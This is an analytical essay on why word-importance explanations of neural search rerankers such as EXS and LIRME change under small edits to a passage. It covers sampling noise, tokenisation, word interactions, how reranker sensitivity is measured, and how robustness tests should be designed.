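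The paper and the thesis also conflict about "life". In the thesis, it is the most positive word in both versions of the passage, so it should appear in both of the paper's lists, but it doesn't. At least one of the paper's two explanations must therefore differ from its counterpart in the thesis, although the text, the reranker and the explainer were nominally the same.

### Words that are not in the passage

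Agarwal lists the ten most positive words for the original passage, after removing stop words. They are "life" (12.80), "thai" (11.54), "fun" (9.95), "contents" (5.60), "thing" (4.48), "people" (4.19), "eat" (2.98), "8139255" (1.22), "persons" (0.62) and "things" (0.54).

Two of these do not occur in the passage. "8139255" is its document number, and "contents" looks like the name of the search index field that holds the text. Most likely, Agarwal's code passed the whole index record, including the number and the field name, to EXS as the document. The printed code supports this reading, because it takes the document straight from the search results and has no step that extracts the passage.

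The same code passes the same search results to the reranker, so the top passage's score of 0.98601 and the other nine scores were probably also scores for records. This would have little effect on the comparison between the ten passages, since they would all have had the same kind of packaging.

It could matter a good deal for the comparison between $D$ and $D'$. Agarwal prints the code that explains $D$ but none for $D'$. The call to EXS takes the document's text as an argument, so a tester could edit the record and pass it on with its number and field name, and the two inputs would differ only by the three edits. If the tester instead typed in the edited passage as plain text, the second input would also lack several items that the first one had, and the explanations would reflect those omissions as well as the edits. Neither the thesis nor the paper specifies which method was used. Anyone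 who repeats the test can rule out this extra difference by printing both inputs before running the explainer.

The stray words work a little like a placebo, because a field name has nothing to do with Thai life and its weight ought to be close to zero. Yet "contents" has a weight of 5.60, which is larger than that of "people", a word in the query. The reranker may really score a text higher when "contents" stands in front of it. If it doesn't, 5.60 is an example of the weight that a meaningless word can get by chance in this set-up, and "thing", "people" and "eat" all have smaller weights. The weight of "thai" is about twice that of "contents". A single placebo is too little to estimate the noise properly, but it suggests that differences among the words from fourth place down should not be taken seriously.

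### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Neither account explains why the paper and the thesis differ, so the following reasons are inferences from what their authors report.

The most obvious one is run-to-run variation. The thesis uses 100 sampled copies, about three for each word that needs a weight, and the printed code sets no random seed. A second run on the same passage would therefore normally draw different copies and could put different words in the top ten.

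If this is why the accounts disagree, then variation between runs is large enough to push "life" out of the top five, and it could also produce much of the difference between $D$ and $D'$. The explanations would still be unstable, but rewording would cause little of the instability, and a user could see the same effect by explaining the original passage twice. Neither account reports a repeated run on the unedited text.

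Another possible explanation is that the settings differed. Saha and colleagues do not state the label rule, the surrogate model or the number of sampled copies behind their EXS result, and a different label rule or threshold could have been enough to change the weights. The software's defaults may also have changed, since the EXS class is called ExplainableSearch in the thesis and EXSPointwiseExplainer in the SIGIR version of the paper. The paper's April 2024 and 2025 versions give the same result, so Saha and colleagues probably kept their original run while the thesis used a newer one.

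Stop words could account for part of the mismatch, because Agarwal removed them from the list and the paper does not mention doing so. The thesis does not print its stop-word list, but "important" may have been on it, which would explain why the word is missing from the thesis's top ten for the original passage. Stop words explain the mismatch over "life" less convincingly. At least five words that Agarwal removed would have had to outweigh "life" to push it out of the paper's top five.

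The index record is another possible cause of the difference. If the paper's run on $D$ used the bare passage and Agarwal's used the record, the two runs had different inputs. The record's extra words would have changed both the sampled copies and the reranker's scores for them.

These reasons can also combine, and the published details are not enough to separate them. The disagreement itself bears on whether EXS explanations survive small edits, because the same authors explained the same passage with the same tool within a few months and obtained different important words. A second laboratory working only from the SIGIR paper would be even less likely to obtain the same list.

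### What the authors claim

Saha and colleagues call the analysis anecdotal and say that the EXS explanations are not stable "for this example". They add that one example does not prove an explainer is not robust and shows only that their library makes a more detailed analysis easy. Agarwal gives the same caveat in the thesis.

In the somewhat bolder first version, Saha and colleagues presented the example as an analysis of both the effectiveness and the robustness of EXS, and concluded that EXS had also failed to pick out the right keywords to explain the passage's relevance. They dropped that conclusion from the SIGIR version but kept the remark about "sanuk". They also changed the stated purpose of the library's evaluation component from measuring the robustness and stability of explanations in 2024 to measuring their fidelity in 2025.

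The library already had measures that could have quantified the difference between the two explanations, and Agarwal had proposed another in the thesis. Neither account applies any of these measures to $D$ and $D'$, and neither reports the reranker's score for the edited passage. Neither gives a LIRME or occlusion result for that passage either, so the test provides no evidence about whether those methods would have been more stable.

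The caution is appropriate because the two accounts contain at most four explanations, all from EXS, for one query and one passage under one reranker. The passage may also be an unusually hard case, since it has only 41 words and is built around a foreign term that the tokenizer splits in two. On the other hand, the edits were mild, and the authors do not describe searching for wording that would break the explainer, as an adversarial test would. They also do not say how they chose the example. If they used the first edit they thought of, such failures are probably not very rare. If they tried several passages and printed the most interesting one, the example is much weaker evidence of how often EXS fails.

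In the SIGIR version, Saha and colleagues write that many studies of explainable search provide mostly anecdotal evidence, and they plan to add a rigorous evaluation framework to the library. In a broader survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) also consider methods for evaluating explanations not yet mature. Agarwal names robustness as one of two priorities for future work, especially robustness to adversarial edits, which can change both a ranker's output and its explanation.

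## Why a word's weight can change sign

In the Thai test, the word whose weight turned negative was "important" in one account and "thai" in the other. The edits changed neither word, and neither account establishes why the sign flipped. The flip could come from chance in the sampling, how the explainer divides a text into words, how the reranker divides it into tokens, fitting a linear model to something that isn't linear, or the reranker's behaviour on garbled text. The reranker may also have responded differently to the edited passage, in which case the weights should change. Each possible cause needs a separate check, and some would remain even if the explainer could make unlimited copies.

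### Sampling noise

An idealised case gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose an explainer makes 100 copies of a document and a certain word survives in 50 of them. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, roughly what the top-k binary rule produces when about half the copies count as relevant. The word has a small true effect and raises the average label by 0.05. The explainer estimates this effect as the difference between the two group averages, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) of

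$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{50} + \frac{0.5^2}{50}} = 0.10$$

The error is twice as large as the effect. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimate falls below zero about 31% of the time, giving the word the wrong sign. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or about 43%. A tester who compared $D$ with a completely harmless $D'$ would see this word flip just as often, and could easily blame the edit.

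More copies help, though slowly at first.

| Copies | Standard error | Wrong sign | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 31% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 6% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 1% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

Agarwal's EXS run used 100 copies and Singh used 2,000. The default in ELI5, a software library whose text explainer works on classifiers, is 5,000. A word with half the effect needs four times as many copies for the same reliability. Even with 100 copies, a word with a true effect of 0.20 would get the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

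A real explanation is harder to estimate than this, because the Thai passage has 31 different words and their weights are all estimated from the same copies. By chance, some words will be missing from many of the same copies, which makes their effects harder to separate. In an ordinary regression with 100 copies, this raises the standard error to about 0.12 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 34%. If twenty of the 31 words had true effects of 0.05, two runs would give opposite signs for about nine of them. A penalty on large weights wouldn't help much, because it shrinks the effects along with the errors.

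Noise is a less convincing explanation for the flip of "thai", which had a weight of 11.54 in Agarwal's first explanation. If the 5.60 for the field name "contents" is one standard error, and nothing else is known about the true weight of "thai", a second run on the same passage would give the word a negative weight about 7% of the time. This estimate is very rough, and it applies to one word chosen in advance. A tester who searches a whole list for a flip is more likely to find one.

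Large measurements of run-to-run variation come from text classification. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, studied Shapley values, which game theorists devised to share out credit among the members of a team. The Shapley value of a word is the average change in the model's output when the word joins a selection of the other words:

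$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{L-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of words, $S$ runs over every selection that leaves out word $i$, and $f$ is the model's output for a selection. The factor in front of the bracket gives every size of selection the same total influence. Since the number of selections doubles with each extra word, most tools estimate the values from a sample. One of these tools, KernelSHAP, fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for random copies, as LIRME does. Unlike LIRME, it counts copies that keep almost all or almost none of the words more heavily, and it requires the word weights to add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text.

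Yang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with five random seeds on 500 texts from each of two collections. One BERT model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and a second judged whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random copies differed between runs. The table shows how similar the token rankings from two runs were (1 means identical order) and how many of the top five tokens the runs had in common.

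| Copies | Reviews: rank correlation | Reviews: shared top five | Sentence pairs: rank correlation | Sentence pairs: shared top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.76 | 4.1 |

With 200 copies, two explanations of the same review typically shared one of their top five tokens. Using 8,000 copies raised the overlap to nearly four, but increased the time per review from about 3.5 seconds to two minutes on a powerful graphics processor. Explanations of longer texts were less consistent, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens, about half the length of the Thai passage. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because single words and short phrases can have a large effect on a classifier's output. As the text grows, there are more phrases to cover, and each is less likely to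 appear intact in the sample.

The study compared rankings and did not count sign flips. But if half the tokens in a text had positive weights, half had negative ones, and every sign held from run to run, the rank correlation would be about 0.75, even if the order within each half were random. The correlations of 0.16 and 0.24 are far lower, so many signs probably changed, unless nearly all the tokens in these texts had the same sign.

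The only evidence for rerankers is the conflict between the two accounts of the Thai passage, and that conflict may come from different settings. The classification figures don't apply exactly to rerankers, because the models, the text lengths and the way of drawing copies all differ, but they show that 100 copies is a small sample for this kind of method.

Noise is the easiest cause to recognise. The tester explains the unedited document repeatedly with different seeds and counts how often each word's weight is positive. If the weight of "important" is positive in twelve runs out of twenty and negative in eight, a flip after an edit is not evidence that the edit caused it. A flip that persists as the number of perturbed copies grows into the thousands must have another cause.

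### Word forms as separate features

An explainer that uses words exactly as written treats "represent" and "represents" as two unrelated features. After the edit to the Thai passage, the surrogate has no weight for "represent" and estimates a new one for "represents". The two weights may be close, as they were here, but the method doesn't require them to be.

In one of Agarwal's explanations, "thing" has a weight of 4.48 and "things" has 0.54. Each occurs once in the passage, in "an important thing in everyday life" and "can represent many things". The first phrase is closer to the query, so the reranker may really respond to the two words differently, but the gap is also small enough to be noise. Either way, a user who wants to know whether the idea of a thing helped this passage gets two different weights.

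Treating each spelling as a separate feature can also produce a true sign flip. Suppose the first occurrence raises the score by 0.10 and the second lowers it by 0.15. While the spellings differ, "thing" gets +0.10 and "things" gets −0.15. An editor then changes "many things" to "many a thing", and the reranker's response to each occurrence stays the same. The explainer now treats both occurrences as one feature. If it removes them together, "thing" gets their sum, −0.05, so its weight changes from positive to negative without any error in the calculation.

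Stemming, as in the term-frequency sampler, avoids this problem by merging the two forms from the start. But the steadier weights may then describe how the reranker responds to a kind of text it never receives in use.

To check for this cause, a tester can add up the weights of all forms of a word in each explanation and see whether the sign still flips. This check is approximate because separately fitted weights don't always add up to the joint effect. It is hardly necessary for the two flips in the Thai test, because "important" occurs once in both versions, "thai" occurs twice in both, and neither has another form in the passage.

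### Words split into tokens

The reranker divides the text in its own way, which may not match the explainer's. Its tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments. It keeps a word whole if the word is in the vocabulary and otherwise splits it into fragments. When Agarwal ran the tokenizer on the first sentence of the passage, it split "sanuk" into "san" and "##uk", where "##" marks a fragment that continues a word. It kept every other word in the sentence whole, including "important" and "everyday".

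Agarwal's suggestion that this split explains the word's negative weight is plausible but untested. In the same thesis, LIRME put "sanuk" at the top of its list using the same reranker and tokenizer. The split was therefore present in all the runs, so it can't by itself explain why their signs differ.

It also can't explain a flip between $D$ and $D'$. "Sanuk" is in fragments in both versions, and its weight was negative in both of the paper's explanations. Tokenisation could cause a flip only if an edit changed how the tokenizer divides a word, and the edits in this test probably didn't. Common inflected forms such as "represents" and "persons" usually have their own entries in the vocabularies of BERT-type models. Misspellings, rare names and technical terms are more likely to be divided differently after an edit than a verb that gains an "s". Agarwal's check doesn't settle whether these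 edits changed how any word was divided, because all three are in the third and fourth sentences, but comparing the tokenizer's output for both full versions would take a minute.

To test the idea about "sanuk", a tester could check that the tokenizer leaves "enjoyment" whole, replace all three occurrences of "sanuk" with it, and mask the new word. If masking "enjoyment" lowers the score, while masking "sanuk" raised it, the reranker does have trouble with the Thai word. The trouble might still come from the word being rare rather than from the split, since tokenizers split rare words.

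In the study by Yang and colleagues, KernelSHAP worked on tokens directly, so it would give "san" and "##uk" separate weights, possibly with opposite signs. EXS and LIRME remove whole words, so they remove both fragments together.

### Joint effects and a linear surrogate

A surrogate gives each word a single weight, regardless of which other words are present. If a word's effect depends on those other words, its weight can only be a rough average of its different effects, and an edit elsewhere in the document can change the sign of that average.

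Take the query "sports car top speed" and an invented document about a Jaguar that uses the word "car" twice. Next to "car", the name "Jaguar" makes the document more relevant. Without "car", the text appears to be about an animal, and the name does harm. Suppose the reranker gives these scores:

| Words left in the copy | Score |
|---|---|
| "Jaguar" and "car" | 0.90 |
| "car" only | 0.70 |
| "Jaguar" only | 0.10 |
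| Neither | 0.40 |

"Jaguar" adds 0.20 when "car" is present and subtracts 0.30 when it is absent. The difference of 0.50 is a joint effect of the two words, and the surrogate has no term for a pair. If $p$ is the share of copies in which a word for "car" survives, an ordinary regression on independently removed words gives

$$w_{\text{Jaguar}} = -0.30 + 0.50\,p$$

Each word is kept half the time, so $p$ is 0.5 and the weight of "Jaguar" is −0.05. An editor then changes one "car" to "automobile", which the reranker treats as equivalent, so the full document still scores 0.90. A copy now loses all mention of a car only if it loses both words, so $p$ rises to 0.75 and the weight of "Jaguar" becomes +0.075.

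The weight of "Jaguar" changed sign even though nobody edited that word. The reranker is the same, both full texts have the same score, and the weights are exact, with no sampling noise. The exact Shapley value of "Jaguar" also changes sign in this example, from −0.05 to about +0.03. Occlusion gives +0.20 both times because it removes only "Jaguar". In the earlier example of a document about cars, the same edit made occlusion drop both words while the surrogate kept them, so neither method is always more stable.

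The formula also shows that a word's weight depends on how often the explainer keeps each word of the original document. If it keeps each word 50% of the time, the weight of "Jaguar" is slightly negative. At 70%, the weight is +0.05. At 60% it is exactly zero, so the name would drop out of the explanation even though removing it from the full text lowers the score by 0.20. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) make a more general version of this point in *Explaining the Explainer*. They show mathematically that LIME's weights for a linear model are proportional to the model's true slopes, but also that poor choices of parameters can make LIME miss important features.

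*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) extends this analysis to documents. It derives formulas for the weights LIME gives when a model responds only if several particular words are all present, the purest form of a joint effect. LIME provably gives no weight to an input the model doesn't use when the model takes tables of numbers, but the paper could not prove the same for text. So even if the reranker ignores a word such as "contents", the word's weight may not be pure noise. Both papers are theoretical and concern LIME in general, so they show what can happen to EXS and LIRME but not how often it does.

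Some measurements on rankers suggest that the misfit is substantial. In *Rank-LIME*, Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) explained lists of ten documents for 50 MS MARCO queries, using eight words per explanation. They then tried to rebuild each ranking from the weights alone and compared the result with the real ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Their method reached 0.61 for BM25 but only 0.47 for a BERT ranker and 0.48 for one based on T5, another language model. A tau of 0.47 means that about 73% of document pairs are in the right order. Averaging EXS explanations over the documents gave 0.39 for BERT, and random weights gave 0.19.

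Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the gap between BM25 and the neural rankers to the neural rankers' more complex behaviour, which linear explanations fit less well. That is probably part of the reason. But the test measures how well the weights reproduce the order of a whole list, while a pointwise explanation only has to describe how the ranker behaves around one document, so 0.39 doesn't measure how badly EXS fits a single passage. BM25 is also not a sum of fixed word values, which may be one reason its figure isn't higher.

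Errors can also come from sources other than the surrogate. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* tested explainers on neural rankers that are interpretable by design, so the explanations could be compared with each feature's true importance. EXS and LIRME were less faithful than a new variant of LIME. The features were numbers rather than words, so the result is weak evidence about language, but it shows that an explainer can be wrong about even a fairly simple ranker. Explainers also use different rules to divide joint effects, which is one likely reason that, as Chowdhury et al. observed in *RankSHAP*, word-level and other feature explanations of rankers often correlate weakly or contradict each other.

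A tester can detect misfit by checking the surrogate's predictions on copies that were not used to fit it. In the Jaguar example, the surrogate for the original document misses all four scores by 0.125. It predicts 0.775 for the full text and 0.825 for the text without "Jaguar", although the reranker scores the full text higher. Adding copies would not reduce these errors, but adding a term for the pair of words would remove them. With 31 words there are 465 possible pairs, so testing them all is rarely practical, but a tester can add terms for a few pairs that include the word whose weight changed sign.

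### Copies unlike any real text

The weights describe the reranker's behaviour on sampled copies, many of which barely read as language. One copy of a message in the ELI5 documentation begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". The documentation's justification for the method is that a simple model often works well in a small neighbourhood of the text, but it is hard to see how this copy belongs to one. If an explainer keeps each word of the Thai passage with probability one half, the average copy loses about half its words, and any given run of five words stays intact in only one copy in 32.

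A reranker trained on ordinary passages is unlikely to have learned to score such fragments sensibly. It still returns a score for each, and the surrogate is fitted to these scores like any others. A word may therefore get a negative weight because it slightly lowers the scores of fragments, even if it doesn't lower the score when it appears in a proper sentence.

Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2022), in *Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance*, show that deleting words can make a test of a BERT-based ranker misleading. In their example, the query is "Where is SIGIR 2022" and the document gives the answer, Madrid. To find out which part of the document corresponds to "Where is", they deleted the rest of the query. This changed the query's meaning, so the ranker rated the document irrelevant, and the best matches were texts about how the expression "Where is" is used.

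Kim and colleagues instead replaced "SIGIR 2022" in the query with another phrase, such as "CIKM 2022", another conference, and added the same phrase to the document. The query remained a normal question. They compared the two approaches on 3,176 cases drawn from 50 queries, testing whether certain document words were necessary for a given part of the query. Words counted as necessary if the ranker classified the document as irrelevant without them.

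With deletion, 98% of exactly matching words passed, but so did 87% of random words. Many of the shortened queries already made the document irrelevant before anything was removed from it, so almost any word could pass. The test gave different verdicts on matching and random words in only 13% of cases. With substitution, 92% of matching words and 33% of random words passed, and the verdicts differed in 68% of cases.

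These figures depend partly on the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant. When Kim and colleagues used the ranker's continuous scores, deletion favoured the matching words in 85% of cases and substitution in 86%. The scores for damaged text still contained useful information, which the binary labels discarded. This may matter for EXS, whose top-k binary rule discards information in a similar way. The experiment is on ranking and covers many cases, but it deleted words from the query, whereas EXS and LIRME delete them from the document. It shows that deletion can change the task given to a ranker, but it doesn't measure how often deleting words from a document reverses a weight.

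Unnatural copies and joint effects are difficult to tell apart, because both make a word's effect depend on what else is missing. The tester can start by computing the weights separately from lightly and heavily cut copies. If "thai" is positive when two or three words are missing and negative when twenty are, the flip comes from texts that no user would search. To find out whether the broken language is responsible, the tester can fill the gaps with neutral words that keep the sentences grammatical. If this changes the sign, the sign depends on how the explainer damages the text; if not, an interaction between the words is the more likely explanation.

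### A real change in the reranker's response

The edit may also have changed what the reranker responds to, and a sign flip is then a correct report.

Researchers often test explanations of classifiers by searching for a modified input that gets the same predicted label as the original but a very different explanation. If they find one, they conclude that the explanation method is unreliable. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that this conclusion does not follow, because a model can reach the same label through different reasoning. Neural networks are highly susceptible to adversarial inputs, so the search may well find cases where the model's reasoning has changed.

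The argument is about classification, but it also applies to rerankers. Equal scores are stronger evidence than equal labels that the model relied on the same words, since a label can stay the same while the score changes a lot, but even equal scores don't guarantee it. However, the argument shows only that a changed explanation might be right, not that it usually is. If defenders of EXS could attribute every flip to a hidden change in the reranker, no test could count against the explainer, so they need separate evidence from the reranker that such a change occurred.

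Four scores are largely enough to tell whether a flip comes from the reranker or the explainer. The tester scores $D$ and $D'$, then scores both again with the word masked. Suppose the intact versions score 0.98 and 0.97. If masking "thai" lowers the first to 0.60 and raises the second to 0.99, the reranker's response to the word has reversed, and EXS correctly reported a flip. If masking lowers the two scores to 0.60 and 0.58, the response has hardly changed, and the flip must come from the explainer or its copies. This comparison tests only the removal of one word from an otherwise intact text, so it can miss changes that appear only when other words are absent too, as the Jaguar example shows.

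For the Thai passage, the tester could also mask the two occurrences of "Thai" separately. The edit added "most" in front of the second occurrence. If that word changed the reranker's response, the effect of masking should change mainly at the second occurrence and stay about the same at the first, two sentences earlier. A similar change at both would suggest a broader shift in how the reranker processes the passage.

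## Choosing the edits and the controls

Comparing the explanations of $D$ and $D'$ is informative only if the tester knows how the two texts differ. Rewording one phrase can also change the grammar, the document's length, its overlap with the query or the claim it makes, and the reranker may respond to any of these. The explainer also adds random variation. To attribute a changed explanation to an edit, the tester has to choose edits with few side effects and measure how much the explanations vary without any edit.

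### What an edit changes besides the wording

The table sorts edits by the part of the text they touch, with a possible edit to the Thai passage for each type.

| Type of edit | Example | What else it may alter |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | "eat together" → "eating together" | Tense, number, grammaticality |
| Function words | "and chat" → "and to chat" | Scope or strength of a claim, length |
| Synonym | "several persons" → "multiple persons" | Shade of meaning, rarity of the word, overlap with the query |
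| Word order | "For Thai people SANUK happens with several persons" → "SANUK happens with several persons for Thai people" | Emphasis, each word's neighbours |
| Spelling | "SANUK" → "sanuk" | How the tokenizer divides the word |
| Whole-sentence paraphrase | "Thai people love to have fun together" → "Having fun in company is something Thai people love" | All of the above, plus level of detail and style |

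Changing a word's inflection can change the meaning of a sentence. For example, replacing "prevents" with "prevented" can turn a general fact into a report of one past case. Edits to function words can also change the meaning, even when the topic stays the same. Swapping the prepositions in "trains from Bangkok to Hanoi" reverses the journey. Stop-word lists usually include function words, so an edit to one can affect the reranker without the word ever appearing in the explanation.

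The main risk with synonyms is that they can change how many words the passage shares with the query. Replacing "life" with "existence" in the Thai passage would roughly preserve the meaning but remove a query word. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested six rerankers on three collections of questions and claims. The rerankers tended to make mistakes when the correct passage matched the query's words much less closely than the best-matching wrong passage did. A tester should therefore edit query words and other words in separate tests.

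Edits to word order leave the document's set of distinct words unchanged, so the explainer fits weights for the same words before and after the edit, and the tester can compare the weights one by one. The drawback is that a cross-encoder processes words in context, and moving a phrase changes the context of the words around it.

The effect of a spelling edit depends heavily on the model. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) measured how well search models find fact-checks for altered claims, so it edited the search input, not the documents. On one test collection, putting the claims in capitals lowered retrieval quality by 23.7 points for one embedding model, all-distilroberta-v1, but did not lower it for another, all-MiniLM-L12-v2. The reranker in the Thai test probably ignores capitals too, since the fragments of "SANUK" in Agarwal's tokenizer output are in lower case. If the explainer also ignores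 them, writing "sanuk" in lower case is a useful placebo, because the explanations before and after the edit should differ only by run-to-run variation.

In the Thai test, "can represents" is ungrammatical and "most" narrows the claim. Because of the error, the test can't distinguish a response to the new word ending from a response to bad grammar. The inflection and function-word edits in the table would have avoided the error and the narrower claim, and replacing "several" with "multiple" was a reasonable choice. Saha and colleagues also made all three changes at once, so we can't tell which one turned a weight negative.

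### Checking that the meaning has not changed

The usual checks don't exactly measure whether $D'$ answers the query as $D$ did, which is a narrower question than whether the two texts mean the same thing in every respect.

Human judges can apply the standard directly if they see the query, but they are slow and expensive, and they can miss a word like "most" when reading quickly. Showing them both versions side by side makes small differences easier to spot but may encourage them to report differences that don't matter for the query. A tester can instead ask some judges to assess $D$ and others $D'$, without telling them which version they have. Judges also disagree about identical texts, so the tester needs several opinions on the original to know how much disagreement is normal.

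An easier check is whether the document keeps its relevance grade, but grades are coarse. The passage collection of the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, a shared evaluation exercise for search, uses four: highly relevant, relevant, topical and non-relevant. A long passage could lose half its useful detail and remain "highly relevant". In the Thai test, Saha and colleagues print the top grade for the original passage but leave the edited passage's grade blank.

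Large language models (LLMs) can grade thousands of documents, but *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reviews evidence that they call documents relevant more readily than human assessors do and that their grades depend on the wording of the instructions and the order of the documents. In one study it describes, most of the LLMs sometimes judged a non-relevant document relevant after researchers inserted query words at random positions. In the paper's own experiments, LLM judges also had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences between search systems. Those experiments compared whole systems, not single edits, but a lenient judge with limited sensitivity seems likely to approve edits that a careful reader would reject.

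An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. Two versions of a document mean the same thing if each follows from the other, so the check has to run in both directions. For example, if something is true of Thai people in general, it is true of most of them, but the reverse doesn't follow. A good entailment model should therefore reject the edit with "most". It could still accept "can represents", because it doesn't test grammar.

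Entailment models also ignore the query, so they may reject a passage because an edit changed a date irrelevant to it. They are neural networks, so a small change of wording can mislead them as it can mislead a reranker. A sensible compromise is to use an entailment model to discard the worst of a large set of edits and then have people read a random sample of the rest alongside the queries.

### How rerankers respond to small edits

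Even a perfect check of meaning doesn't guarantee that the reranker treats two documents alike. The expectation that it should is older than the work on explanations. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, start from the premise that "similar documents should receive similar retrieval scores". They derive it from the cluster hypothesis, a long-standing idea in search research that closely related documents tend to be relevant to the same requests. They call a ranker stable at level $K$ if

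$$|f(d + v) - f(d)| \leq K\,\|v\|$$

where $d$ is a list of numbers describing a document and query, $v$ is a change to those numbers and $\|v\|$ is the size of the change. The smaller $K$ is, the less the score can move.

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) applies the same requirement to explanations. However, Goren and colleagues' formula is difficult to apply to text because there is no obvious way to measure the size of an edit. An edit involving "most" and one involving "multiple" each change one word, but they may affect a cross-encoder very differently.

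Goren and colleagues studied non-neural rankers that used numeric features. Their data came from competitions in which students revised documents to raise their rank. They found that a flexible model built from decision trees produced less robust rankings than a linear one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, 2021) later found that neural rankers were less robust than older methods in most cases, though only one of their five tasks involved changed documents.

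MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, provide the most detailed measurements of particular kinds of edits. They altered thousands of passages from two collections and compared the scores before and after. A pair counts as 0 if the two scores differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise as +1 if the altered passage scored higher or −1 if the original did. Each ranker's threshold is the median score gap between neighbouring passages in its top ten for the TREC queries. The table gives the averages for monoBERT and for a cross-encoder built on the base version of T5, each calculated from 4,211 to 9,260 pairs.

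| Change to the passage | monoBERT, TREC | monoBERT, ANTIQUE | T5, TREC | T5, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing words to their dictionary forms | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| Shuffling only the prepositions | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Adding common misspellings | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.38 |
| Shuffling the sentences | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Removing stop words and punctuation | +0.18 | −0.25 | −0.74 | −0.64 |
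| Shuffling the words within sentences | −0.38 | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.65 |

The figure of −0.42 means the original clearly beat the altered version 42 percentage points more often than the reverse. An average near zero can mean either that the ranker hardly reacted or that strong reactions in opposite directions cancelled out. Most of these changes affect the whole passage, and several damage its meaning, so they show which properties of a text a reranker can respond to but not how much changing one word's ending would matter.

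Two further ABNIRML results are closer to the Thai test. In one, fluent English speakers had corrected the grammar and word choice of faulty sentences. The corrected version scored clearly higher than the faulty one more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points for monoBERT and 14 for the T5 model. An error like "can represents" may therefore lower a score slightly by itself. The other test used 3,421 sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases in an existing collection. The two scores differed by more than the threshold in 82% of pairs for monoBERT and 91% for the T5 model.

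By definition, about half of the neighbouring passages in a top ten differ by at least the threshold, so paraphrases moved the score surprisingly far. But the comparison is not quite fair, because top-ten passages all score well, which may bring their scores unusually close together, and the queries for the paraphrases were just noun phrases found in both sentences. Many paraphrases also differ by much more than a light edit. Even BM25 scored 60% of the pairs differently, which MacAvaney and colleagues attribute to differences in length.

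A reranker's sensitivity to an edit can depend on the random seed used in training. MacAvaney and colleagues trained monoBERT with five different seeds and found that, after they removed stop words and punctuation, the average preference ranged from −0.33 to +0.31. Two rerankers with the same design and training data can therefore have opposite preferences, so a report of a robustness test has to name the exact trained model, not just its type.

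Using an LLM to write the paraphrases raises a further problem. Earlier studies found that neural retrievers, the models that search the whole collection in the first step, often rank LLM-written passages above human-written ones with the same content. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the text, and notes that LLM rewrites may also be more coherent.

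*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) disputes the perplexity explanation. It tests how often a retriever prefers whichever of two equivalent passages is more predictable to it. On a collection of scientific claims, Contriever did so 42.2% of the time, and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO, both below the 50% expected by chance. The paper instead links the preference for LLM-generated text to training on relevance data, as does *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which covers 13 retrievers and 14 collections.

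These studies cover many documents but not cross-encoders. If rerankers have a similar preference, an LLM paraphrase could change the score through its style alone. A tester can reduce the problem by having the same LLM write two paraphrases of each document and comparing the two.

People who write documents can also exploit this sensitivity. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that changing as little as one word could raise a document's rank under rerankers built on BERT and T5. A test of ordinary robustness should therefore use edits chosen without regard to their effect on the ranking.

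### Scores, single edits and enough documents

The tester should record both the reranker's score and the document's rank before and after each edit, because neither number can replace the other. Goren and colleagues point out that a large change in score can leave the ranking unchanged. In the list for the Thai query, the third passage could lose almost all of its score and stay third, while the top passage would drop to second if it lost 0.002.

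Scores close to 1 also hide differences, because the function that maps them to the range from 0 to 1 compresses the ends. Before that step, the reranker's scores for the top four passages would be about 4.26, 4.12, 3.87 and −7.56. These raw scores are better for judging whether an edit changed the score, and the gaps between neighbouring documents give a scale for the change, as in ABNIRML.

The tester should apply edits one at a time. For the Thai passage, this gives three documents, each with one change. If "thai" turns negative only in the version with "most", that word is the likely cause. If "thai" stays positive in all three, the edits may matter only in combination, and the tester can add the versions with two changes. With the original and the full $D'$, this makes eight texts, enough to measure the effect of every edit with and without the others.

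Testing one passage can't show how often explanations change, however carefully the tester edits it. If the only document tested fails, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 2.5% to 100%. If 30 of 100 independent documents fail, the interval narrows to roughly 21% to 40%. In their survey, Saha and colleagues cite their own study to say that EXS and LIRME explanations are "often unstable" under minor edits, but their published test of EXS on one passage can't establish how often this happens.

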